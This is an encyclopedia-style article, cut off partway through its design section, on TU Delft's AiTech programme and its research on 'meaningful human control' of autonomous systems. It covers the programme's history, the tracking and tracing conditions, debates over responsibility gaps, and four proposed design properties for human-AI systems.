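# AiTech at TU Delft and its research on meaningful human control

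## What is AiTech, and how did it come about?

AiTech is an interdisciplinary research programme at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), in the Netherlands. Its members study how people can keep control of systems that act with some autonomy, and answer for what those systems do. Such systems include partly self-driving cars, robots and software that ranks job applicants. The university launched the programme in 2018 and later began calling it an institute. Its central idea is "meaningful human control", which means control that makes it fair to hold people responsible for what a system does. TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* gives the example of an Uber fare that soars because people are fleeing a terrorist attack. Software sets the fare, but a person should be able to lower it and should be answerable for it.

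### The responsibility gap and the origin of the phrase

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias asked who is to blame when a machine that learns does harm. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies in the manual what it will do, so the operator can predict its behaviour and takes on responsibility along with control. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. But a learning machine's rules keep changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that stores images of the terrain it has crossed, uses them to choose its route, and ends up in a hole. The operator on Earth did not command this, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered only after landing. Matthias called this a responsibility gap because nobody had enough control to be justly blamed. He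 thought society had to either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

A third option is to put a person back in charge. Matthias considered this for a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, but dismissed it in a footnote because the program is meant for places that have no experienced pathologist, so requiring one to check every result would defeat its purpose. That objection is fair for the cancer program, but much less convincing for a car with a driver in it or recruitment software used by a personnel department. In those cases somebody is present anyway, and the question is what that person can know and do. This is roughly the question the Delft researchers take up.

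The phrase they adopted, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. It spread through *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons. The British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always stay under human control, but its Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be legal. Article 36 objected that a promise of "human control" means very little by itself, since some human always sets some parameters of a mission.

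So the group asked for more in every individual attack. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed a given target, and the likely effects of the attack. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) credit Article 36 with bringing the phrase "meaningful human control" to prominence, and they explain why it appealed to many states more than a ban did. It allowed some autonomy in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and diplomats could avoid the old dispute over how to define "autonomy". Some of that appeal surely came from the phrase's vagueness. They acknowledge that what it requires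 in practice is still an open question.

### The founding of the programme

AiTech began with a request from Karel Luyben, then rector of TU Delft. The Association of Universities in the Netherlands had set up a research programme called Digital Society, and Luyben wanted to know whether his university could play a part. According to TU Delft's *Human control of artificial intelligence*, he turned to Inald Lagendijk, a professor in the computer science faculty, and Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of the ethics of information technology. They walked around the campus to see who was already working with AI, and found a lot of it, in decision-support programs, robots, drones and nearly self-driving cars. The researchers they met were enthusiastic, but when questioned more closely, most were unsure how their systems worked or what an error in the input would lead to.

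Lagendijk said institutions were busy issuing codes of behaviour but paid little attention to how engineers and designers could meet them, so AiTech would work on the technical measures. Elisa Giaccardi from industrial design and Martijn Wisse from mechanical engineering joined the team, with Luuk Mur as secretary. The budget was €2 million, half from the university's Executive Board and half from the faculties involved. The organisers borrowed the economist Mariana Mazzucato's strategy of setting a distant goal and letting researchers plan their own way to it, even in competition with one another. Lagendijk said he would be delighted if, after two years, there were "four or five examples" in which the team had defined meaningful human control more clearly and built it into technical systems.

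### Eight posts, five postdocs

TU Delft's vacancy notice *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, dated 27 August 2018, offered eight fully funded postdoctoral posts. The plan covered four faculties: electrical engineering, mathematics and computer science; mechanical engineering; industrial design; and technology, policy and management, where the ethicists work. Each postdoc would have supervisors from two faculties and split their time between those faculties and a shared AiTech office on campus.

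Applicants proposed their own projects, which had to meet three criteria. Each project had to raise awareness of human control of applied AI, define human control for its particular case in a form the researcher could quantify, and lead to a technical application. The notice suggested topics ranging from machine learning that respects ethical and legal constraints to design methods for teams of people and artificial partners.

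Only five projects seem to have come of this. TU Delft mentioned five when the team introduced itself to other researchers in September 2019. In an interview, TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, a professor of haptic human-robot interaction and by then the programme's head, also spoke of five postdocs. It is unclear what happened to the other three posts. The five are almost certainly the researchers who share first authorship of the programme's joint paper, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021). All of them spoke at the 2019 meeting, and the titles of their talks, listed in TU Delft's *1st AiTech Symposium*, are the best short guide to each one's work.

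Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, from the computer science faculty, spoke on uncertainty as a driving force for human control. The following May he presented a workshop paper on estimating values and norms with more confidence. Evgeni Aizenberg, from the same faculty, worked on human rights. Maria Luce Lupetti, from industrial design, talked about "embodied manifestos" of partnerships between people and AI. Niek Beckers and Arkady Zgonnikov were both from mechanical engineering. Beckers wanted to quantify users' trust in intelligent systems, and Zgonnikov studied how predictable the interactions between people and AI are. None of the five belonged to the ethicists' faculty. The philosophy came mostly from van den Hoven and his colleague Filippo Santoni de Sio, who gave the first talk of the day after Lagendijk's opening.

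### "Designing for Human Rights in AI"

Aizenberg's project crossed faculties much as the organisers had intended, since he wrote its main paper with van den Hoven. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) criticises engineers for offering technical fixes for discrimination without studying the people affected. It also argues that those who called for more ethical AI stressed fairness and transparency but often could not say how to proceed.

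Their proposal is based on a "values hierarchy", an idea from earlier work in the philosophy of engineering. At the top is an abstract value, such as privacy. Stakeholders translate it into norms, which are properties the system should have. For privacy, these might be informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erase one's data. Each norm then leads to a design requirement. Consent becomes an explicit opt-in, and confidentiality becomes homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them. None of these steps is a deduction, and the same value may lead to quite different norms in another setting. Each lower item is there "for the sake of" the one above it, and the stakeholders have to give their reasons for every link, so that someone who disagrees can point to the link they reject.

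Aizenberg and van den Hoven chose the values of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights for the top of the hierarchy. Human dignity is the root, supported by freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life. Below those are non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and safety, the more familiar aims of AI ethics. Everything further down depends on the case, and designers have to work it out through several rounds of interviews, surveys, imagined scenarios and prototypes.

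One of their examples is a university that wants software to advise students on their choice of courses. A program can match courses to grades and specialisation, but a human counsellor also draws out interests the student had not thought of and offers support in anxious moments. A designer who looks only at the official goal of the task will miss this. The process may end in dividing the work between counsellor and program, or in the conclusion that AI has no place there. In the second case, people can use the hierarchy to trace which right AI would have failed to uphold.

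In the paper, Aizenberg and van den Hoven argue more from rights than from control, but they connect the two when they discuss software that scores employees. If staff cannot contest a score, they have to behave in ways that fit the algorithm's definition of a good employee. A system that respects their freedom therefore has to give reasons they can understand and dispute, and leave someone the discretion to decide an individual case differently.

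Aizenberg and van den Hoven acknowledge that they leave open who picks the stakeholders, how to tell whether they agree, when to stop iterating, and whether an outside body should certify the process. These questions matter because the requirements draw their authority from the people who took part. In 2020 the method was also still a roadmap without a full worked case. The project's page, TU Delft's *Designing for human rights in AI*, lists one design exercise, in which a master's student, Jeroen ter Haar Romenij, designed a job-search platform. Applicants use it to explore vacancies by task, so that they and employers describe the work in the same terms. Hiring remained the main application. *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments* (Aizenberg, Dennis and van den Hoven, 2023) discusses how these assessments affect applicants' say over how they present themselves.

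The project is also in slight tension with AiTech's demand that postdocs quantify human control. Aizenberg and van den Hoven hold that a concept like non-discrimination cannot always be treated mathematically. They may well be right, but their view makes Lagendijk's target harder to check.

### The Agora, and a new director

Because their backgrounds were so different, Abbink recalled, the postdocs first had to work hard to integrate each other's methods. They did much of this at the Agora, a weekly meeting that anyone could attend and contribute to. The team advertised it widely after the full-day symposium of 26 September 2019. At the symposium, the audience analysed examples of AI failures, and the team and two keynote speakers, Gerhard Fischer and Erwin Boer, gave talks.

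Some Agora speakers came from elsewhere. On 18 November 2020 Mario Alberto Sosa Hidalgo presented unfinished research on how data scientists reflect on their own practice and how their reflections compare with outside critiques of data science, according to VU Amsterdam's *Presentation at AITech Agora (TU Delft)* (2020). By the spring of 2022 people could attend in person or online, and the organisers sent invitations every two weeks. TU Delft's *AiTech Agora* (2022) announces a lunchtime session on 25 May with Alessandro Bozzon, a professor of human-centred AI who had recently joined the core team. Bozzon called himself a novice in meaningful human control and proposed to ask the audience how his work related to it. The main product of these discussions was the joint paper of 2021, which took the group about three years and proposes four properties for engineers to aim at.

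Lagendijk was scientific director in late 2019, when he helped present the first Dutch national research agenda for AI to the head of the country's research council. TU Delft still described Abbink as a core team member in June 2020, and by December 2023 he was scientific director; the exact date of the handover is unclear. Abbink studies how people and machines can steer together. In the 2023 interview, he warned that users risk becoming a "moral crumple zone" because designers automate whatever they can and leave users to sort things out when the system meets a situation it cannot handle. He rejects the term "autonomous system", arguing that there are only systems with autonomous properties, which people develop, use and abuse.

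### The Handbook and the Centre

The publisher Edward Elgar released the *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* in 2024. Its editors are Abbink, Cavalcante Siebert, van den Hoven, Santoni de Sio, Giulio Mecacci and Daniele Amoroso. The sixteen chapters are divided into four parts, covering philosophy and ethics, law and governance, design and engineering, and interdisciplinary perspectives. Most chapters deal with automated transport, decision-support software, robots and AI in medicine and care, or the military.

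The chapters cover a wide range of topics. Bo argues that international criminal law already obliges states to ensure meaningful human control over weapons, Ficuciello and two co-authors write about surgical robots, and Di Nucci asks whether there can be too much control. The editors share some of Di Nucci's concern. Abbink and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot be drunk, and that loosening human control sometimes makes people safer. The editors also decline to defend a single notion of meaningful human control, so the book contains several definitions.

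On 1 October 2024, the university celebrated the book and the opening of a new Centre for Meaningful Human Control. Around 100 researchers and practitioners came, according to TU Delft's *Launch of the Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024), including a member of the European Parliament and a specialist from the Dutch vehicle authority. Abbink directs the Centre with two of the former postdocs, Cavalcante Siebert and Zgonnikov. Its mission is to connect academics with practitioners who design, build and assess systems.

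The organisers also invited a critic, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, to speak. According to the abstract in Mondai's *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024), he argued that theories of meaningful human control may miss their own point by concentrating on intention and intervention, when responsibility depends mostly on knowledge. He also argued that where an AI outperforms people, the way to avoid harm may be to find that out and then commit to deferring to the AI. His first point seems less damaging than it sounds, since Article 36 put information first on its list in 2013 and the Centre itself speaks of giving people the right amount of "knowledge, time, and responsibility". His second point conflicts with Abbink's view, in the 2023 interview, that responsibility requires a realistic chance to step in, because someone who has promised in advance not to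 intervene has given up that chance.

### Neighbours at Delft, and the years since

The Centre took over the expertise of AiTech and a separate project on automated driving, according to TU Delft's *Meaningful Human Control Center*. It is connected to the rest of the university mainly through people. Some of the postdocs moved on to Delft's 24 AI labs. Zgonnikov, for instance, directs the HERALD Lab with Luca Laurenti, and TU Delft lists Abbink and Cavalcante Siebert among the lab's associated faculty. Van den Hoven is scientific director of the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, according to HCSS, a think tank in The Hague.

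AiTech is linked to the Delft Design for Values Institute through method and publicity. Aizenberg and van den Hoven used the approach that the institute promotes, and AiTech's 2018 vacancy notice appeared on the Design for Values website. The evidence is weaker for a tie to the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, a Dutch consortium on AI that works alongside people. Catholijn Jonker, a co-author of AiTech's joint paper, wrote a Handbook chapter with Cavalcante Siebert and a third colleague on "hybrid" systems of people and AI that reflect on their own reasoning, but this overlap in subject is not evidence of shared projects. None of these centres appears among AiTech's original funders.

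It is hard to tell what the new Centre has done since it opened. AiTech's news page stops in July 2022. The Centre's description was still online in June 2026, but there seems to be no dated public record of events or projects under its name in 2025 or 2026. Individual researchers at Delft have continued to work on the subject, including the traffic engineer Simeon Calvert in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025).

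## What does the Delft account mean by meaningful human control?

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out the theory that AiTech builds on. At the time, the phrase "meaningful human control" was too vague for lawyers and engineers to derive rules from it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use can understand what it does, and that others may hold that person responsible for it. Both conditions come from a theory of how people control their own actions.

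### From the loop to guidance control

A common proposal is to keep a human "in the loop" while the machine works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this is not enough. An operator may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter most morally. The job may be to press a button whenever a light goes on, with no information that would justify doing anything else. Even a person with real influence may be unable to react properly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do. A state that simply names a responsible officer may also treat that officer unfairly and then fail to get a conviction, because criminal liability usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

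The Delft researchers needed an account of the kind of control that makes blame fair, and they looked for it in the debate on free will. Incompatibilists hold that nobody can be responsible for an action that earlier causes fully explain, while compatibilists hold that people can be if they have the right sort of rational control. Compatibilism suits the case of machines better because it does not tie responsibility to a special human power that would be missing once someone delegated a decision to a machine.

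They chose the compatibilist theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that a responsible agent has "guidance control", which has two parts. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, it must lead the agent to recognise strong reasons for or against acting and to act on them. An agoraphobic who sees someone in need of help across the street fails this condition if her phobia keeps her indoors even though she knows she ought to go. Second, the process must be the agent's own. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for those effects, and she must base these views on evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the coin toss as her method and cannot blame it for the result, whereas a brainwashed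 person has not adopted the process that leads to her actions.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by treating an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. They appeal to philosophers who hold that the mind extends into tools and surroundings, but the argument probably does not need so strong a claim, because Fischer and Ravizza already assess processes, and a process can include an operator, a screen and a computer as well as a brain. Ownership, the second condition, is harder to extend because a person's relation to her own habits of thought is very different from a programmer's relation to a weapon that somebody else will fire, so this condition changes more than the first.

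### Tracking

The first condition is that a system must be "responsive to the *human* moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. To make "responsive" precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer sees Roger Federer win the Wimbledon final on television and concludes that he is this year's champion. He is, but rain had interrupted the match and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, yet she does not know it, because she would have believed the same if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore required two further things of knowledge:

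- If the proposition were false, the person would not believe it.
- If it were true, she would believe it.

These conditionals are about what would happen in other possible situations. The "if" of elementary logic is too weak for them because it makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false.

A weapon system tracks the facts if it would report children at a target whenever there were any and report none when there weren't. It must also track reasons. If the supposed children turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's moral reasons might change, and the system's behaviour would have to change with them.

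A program that learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs shows why it matters to ask about other situations. It gets every new picture right, but it does so by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. To track wolves, the program would have to label the wolf in the picture at hand correctly, still do so if the wolf stood on grass, and withhold the label if a husky stood in snow. It fails the last test, so its good record depends on the pictures it happens to receive. Someone who relied on it would have no control over what it did with different ones. No program passes such tests in every setting, so somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

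The definition requires the reasons to be human but doesn't specify whose they must be. They may be a designer's or a legislator's instead of the operator's, so a car that obeys the traffic rules against its driver's wishes can still be under meaningful human control. Deciding which reasons are "relevant" also requires a moral judgement. Two people may accept the definition and still disagree about whether a particular system satisfies it, because they disagree about which norms the system should follow.

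### Tracing

Theorists of responsibility use the term "tracing" for cases in which someone is to blame because of what they did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea instead, that person would be responsible.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven needed a version that covers several people and a machine. Their example is an airline pilot who relies on a collision avoidance system, which steers the aircraft away when another comes too close. In a split-second emergency the pilot should normally defer to the system, although he can override it. Before the flight, he has a duty to check that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do, or to have others check it for him. If he neglects this duty and later cannot avoid a collision, he is responsible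 because he neglected the check. But he also has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, that person may be responsible. Designers also have a duty to make such checks feasible.

The resulting condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Being in a position to understand is enough, because otherwise people could escape responsibility by choosing not to learn about the system.

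At least one person must have both kinds of understanding; it is not enough for different people in the organisation to have one each. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' business. The commanders accept that it is their business, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. Nobody is well placed to prevent the harm, because those who could foresee it do not think it is their job to prevent it. This is a responsibility gap, and it arises without any ill will. The condition therefore requires somebody with both the knowledge and the motive to act beforehand, as well as identifying who is to blame afterwards.

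A system can meet both conditions without being good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what she wants for her reasons, and that she is plainly culpable. They are surely right about her culpability. But it is odd to call a wish for military advantage, whatever the consequences, a moral reason that the weapon ought to track. This suggests that the word "reason" is ambiguous.

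### Near and distant reasons

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) tried to make tracking usable by ordering reasons. They started from the traffic psychologist John Michon's division of driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control, and added reasons less directly tied to the act of driving, such as laws and social norms.

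Suppose a driver steers right because she wants to leave the motorway. She also wants to go home, to get to bed early so that she is rested, and ultimately to do well in her profession. All of these reasons explain the same movement. The intention to steer right is the most "proximal" reason, and the others are increasingly "distal". Distal reasons usually come earlier and are more complex, and they affect the car only through more proximal ones. Only the relative order matters, so the scale still applies to a vehicle on Mars that may respond to a steering command some 14 minutes late. Drivers typically hold the proximal reasons, while policy-makers and society at large hold many of the distal ones.

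The scale helps explain how a car can follow its driver's commands and still be out of control. In 2016 a Tesla on "autopilot" drove into a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. The car would have braked if he had pressed the pedal, so it responded to his proximal intentions. But it did not respond to his intention to arrive safely. Its sensors did not detect the lorry, and it did not slow down and stop when he ignored its warnings to take the wheel.

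The same distinction is useful for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent would be of little use if she approved every message. She therefore has to write down her distal reasons in advance, such as the confidentiality of unpublished work, and revise them after inspecting what the agent did.

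Ordering reasons does not settle which should prevail when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that designers still have to make moral choices. Kozlovski (2025) adds in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons sometimes do not settle a choice at all.

### Veluwenkamp's objection

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022), also a philosopher at Delft, objects that this literature conflates two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, which many philosophers take to be a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

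Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write mostly about intentions and plans, which count as motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that guidance control cannot be about motivating reasons. A drug addict has plenty of them, since she wants the drug and believes it will give her a high. She lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. If meaningful human control gets its plausibility from theories of guidance control, a system should track normative reasons, whether near or distant. A system designed to track intentions instead may carry out people's mistakes.

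This correction leads to a second problem. Some reasons are agent-relative, which means that they refer to the person who has them: I should visit this woman because she is *my* mother. Others are agent-neutral: I should visit her because it would produce happiness, and anyone in my place would have the same reason. Classical utilitarians, and many other consequentialists, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp's argument then has three premises:

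1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part, because no reasons belong to the operator that do not equally belong to the designer.

The account therefore conflicts with a large family of ethical theories, which is awkward for a framework meant for engineers of any moral outlook.

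A utilitarian might object to the third premise because operators and designers are in different circumstances. An operator can brake and a designer can add a sensor, so they have reasons to do different things. That is true, but the difference lies in what each person knows and can do, which is a matter for tracing.

Veluwenkamp sees three ways forward. Defenders of the account could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then lose the support of consequentialists. They could say that systems should track motivating reasons, but would then need a new justification, because theories of individual responsibility would no longer provide one. The third option, which he prefers, is to give up the second premise and let tracing alone determine who is responsible, while tracking only ensures that the system responds to the right reasons and facts.

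Veluwenkamp's proposal fits the 2018 definition well, because that definition doesn't specify whose reasons a system must track, but it fits later work less well. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) ask whose plans shaped the behaviour of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They conclude that some of the blame belongs to the company, which wanted to test unfinished features on public roads, and to the state authorities, who wanted to attract technology firms. Under Veluwenkamp's proposal, they would have to base that conclusion on what Uber and the authorities knew and could have done, which seems feasible and perhaps more convincing.

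The commander who attacks unlawfully is a harder case. If tracking concerns normative reasons, her weapon fails the condition, because the laws of war count against the attack and the weapon does not respond to them. The weapon is therefore not under meaningful human control, yet she is fully to blame. Tracking could then still be a sensible design requirement, but it could not be necessary for holding someone responsible.

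The account's founders do not seem to have replied in full. One of the researchers Veluwenkamp criticises suggested to him that proximal reasons might be the motivating ones and distal reasons the normative ones. Veluwenkamp rejects this because both motivating and normative reasons can be proximal or distal, and Baum and colleagues agree with him. Kozlovski defends using "reasons" loosely, as a placeholder for goals, plans, norms and values, because this lets the framework adapt to different settings. But he also says that a car should ignore a passenger's goal of causing a traffic jam. The justification for ignoring that goal is presumably a normative reason, so a flexible framework still needs Veluwenkamp's distinction.

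### Four responsibility gaps

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, like Matthias before them, described the responsibility gap as a single problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "responsibility" covers at least four things, and that AI can weaken each for different reasons.

The *culpability gap* is the one Matthias described, in which something goes wrong and nobody is fairly to blame. A self-driving car may depend on a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers and several public agencies. If the system also learns, it may cause a crash that nobody involved could have predicted or prevented. Learning makes the problem worse but did not create it, since large bureaucracies have long produced harms that no single official can answer for.

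People also owe one another explanations when nobody is accusing anyone, and a *moral accountability gap* arises when they cannot give those explanations. The usual cause is that a system is opaque. A doctor who relies on a deep-learning system for a diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient why she reached it, and the system's designers may not know either. Trade secrecy can have the same effect even when the software's makers understand it.

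The *public accountability gap* concerns officials, who must justify their decisions to a public forum. When a government automates its decisions, discretion moves from case workers who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms. Some American states used contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and when it made mistakes, the contractors could not or would not explain them.

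An *active responsibility gap* arises when engineers, managers or users do not recognise their duty to prevent future harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine the manager of an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effects on privacy are not her concern. They also imagine soldiers who know the law but misuse a new weapon because of poor training and pressure from superiors.

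With these distinctions they criticise three common reactions. "Fatalists" such as Matthias treat the problem as new and insoluble, but they look only at culpability and only at machines that learn. "Solutionists" expect one tool to fix everything. Technical solutionists, for example, propose explainable AI. But even if an expert can reconstruct a decision months later, the user may not have been able to foresee it. Explanation is not always necessary either, since a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon is to blame for the result even if nobody can explain it. Legal solutionists propose compensation without fault, or legal personhood for machines. These schemes may compensate victims, but they give professionals little reason to prevent harm, especially in companies that can easily afford to pay.

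"Deflationists" deny that there is much of a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller pointed out in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept robot failures too if the technology reduces risk overall and for each person affected, and if its makers keep failures as rare as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas its meaning for AI is in dispute. They also object to a standard of technical feasibility because it would let experts decide how much risk the public should bear. Courts have moved away from such deference to the profession in medical negligence cases.

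### Do the gaps exist, and do they matter?

The most searching challenge comes from Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. He counts a case as a responsibility gap only if the system's autonomy is why nobody is responsible. He imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to identify the risks. She can neither control nor predict what it does, and it injures bystanders. She is obviously to blame, because she was negligent. She would be even more to blame if she had known the risk was high or had wanted to cause harm.

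This leaves believers in the gap with a dilemma. They can say that a machine's autonomy excuses even negligence and malice, which is absurd. Or they can admit that it does not, and then they have to describe the people it does excuse, who must have taken due care and yet would have been to blame if an ordinary machine had caused the same harm. Königs allows that such cases may exist, but says nobody has properly specified them. He also argues that gaps would be fairly harmless if they did occur, and rejects the two main fears, that they would encourage dangerous behaviour and that they would make using autonomous weapons unjust.

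The dilemma is effective against Matthias, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci already concede part of it when they blame the commander who deploys an unpredictable weapon. It is less effective against their broader view, because Königs deliberately sets aside harms that many people contribute to. His engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone, whereas the 2018 paper involves both programmers and commanders, and each group's mistake may be reasonable given what it has heard from the other. Königs could answer that whoever failed to train the commanders was negligent. Often that will be true, but it depends on what standard of training people could reasonably have expected for a new kind of system, which is again a question about what due care means.

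Other critics fault the concept of a responsibility gap itself. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Veluwenkamp has since called the current concept defective, and in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) he divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

The Delft account could still hold even if much of this is right. Kozlovski describes it as neutral on whether responsibility gaps are possible, and Veluwenkamp remarked in 2022 that even someone who denies them should want the right person to have control. In addition, Königs's argument is about blame, so it does not apply to the doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis or the welfare claimant who cannot find out why her payments stopped.

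## How can engineers design for meaningful human control?

In the Delft account, tracking and tracing describe how a system should relate to people, but they don't specify the sensors, screens or training that engineers would need to bring this about. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report that Mary Cummings called the concept of meaningful human control ill defined, Merel Ekelhof thought it ignored the context in which people operate these systems, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio found that it lacked concrete design guidelines. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio defend the Delft account, so their criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), which reviews proposals about autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2021, similarly attributes the concept's limited use in law and policy to a lack of clarity.

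### Four properties and two cases

AiTech's answer came out as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022. The team used a method that the design researcher Kees Dorst calls abductive thinking: a designer knows what value she wants to create and the principle by which it should work, and has to invent the thing that will deliver it. Here the value was meaningful human control and the principle was tracking and tracing. The team brainstormed solutions, grouped them by theme and condensed them into four properties of a human-AI system, meaning the people, the AI components and their setting taken together:

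1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain, and the AI stays within it.
2. The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task and of each other.
3. The people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their responsibility.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. In their view, a system that completely lacks one of them is not under meaningful human control. Each property is a matter of degree, and they expect an improvement in any of them to improve tracking or tracing. Brainstorming can't prove such claims, so it is fairer to judge the properties by how well they work on cases such as the two the team provides.

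The first is a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. The driver needn't hold the wheel, but she must watch the road throughout and take over when she gets a visual alert and a loud sound. The car does not monitor whether she is watching, and the manufacturer stresses in its advertising how much the car can do alone.

The second is a video interview. Applicants record answers to set questions, and software scores them for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness based on their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on videos of the employer's current staff and their annual appraisals. Everyone who reaches the employer's pass mark goes through to the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody gets an explanation. The employer hopes to save money and hire more diverse staff, though greater diversity seems doubtful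 because the software learned what a good employee is from the current staff.

### What a system can do and what it ought to do

Car makers use "operational design domain" to mean the conditions in which a driving system can work, such as certain types of road, weather and traffic. A *moral* operational design domain also states where people ought to use the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but ought not to be. For the car, the relevant reasons include safety, shorter journeys and the independence of older people. For the video interview, the employer may want less discrimination and more applicants, while the applicants want a say in how they present themselves.

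To define the domain, designers first model the setting and everything in it that affects the system. They then use case reviews, interviews and workshops to find out which moral reasons matter there. After that, they have to keep the AI within that domain. Aviation offers some precedents, such as geofencing, which keeps a drone out of a given area, and flight envelope protection, which blocks pilot commands that would take the aircraft beyond its limits.

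These techniques work for physical boundaries, but moral ones are much harder to enforce. A designer could try to guarantee that a bad outcome stays below some probability, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that such guarantees would hold in practice. People disagree about moral boundaries and often cannot quantify them, so the boundaries remain unclear. The researchers therefore leave it to people to decide when the system should depart from its domain, or whether to use AI there at all. This is sensible, but in a case like hiring it makes the moral domain closer to a documented agreement than to an engineering constraint, because a geofence cannot detect that an applicant has lost her say in how she presents herself.

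### Compatible representations

People and machines also need compatible representations of who does what, what each can do, and which reasons matter. If a driver believes the car is steering but its software has handed control to her, nobody is steering. Designers have to decide how detailed these representations need to be. A car might need only a pedestrian's position and path, or also her height, age and likely intentions.

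In hiring, the most important representation is that of competence. Employers and applicants may understand "teamwork" or "creativity" differently, and the video software equates these qualities with whatever correlates with good appraisals. Fixing this would take more than a better screen, because the employer would first have to define competence for the job.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest co-active design, which helps designers work out what people and machines need to observe and predict about each other, and when to communicate it. They also suggest that a car can test whether someone has understood its intention by beginning a manoeuvre before committing to it. A third suggestion is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. It is probably not enough by itself, because it tends to assume that people plan rationally, and people systematically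 depart from rational planning.

### Ability, authority and responsibility

The third property comes from work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues on how people and machines share control. It amounts to an ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

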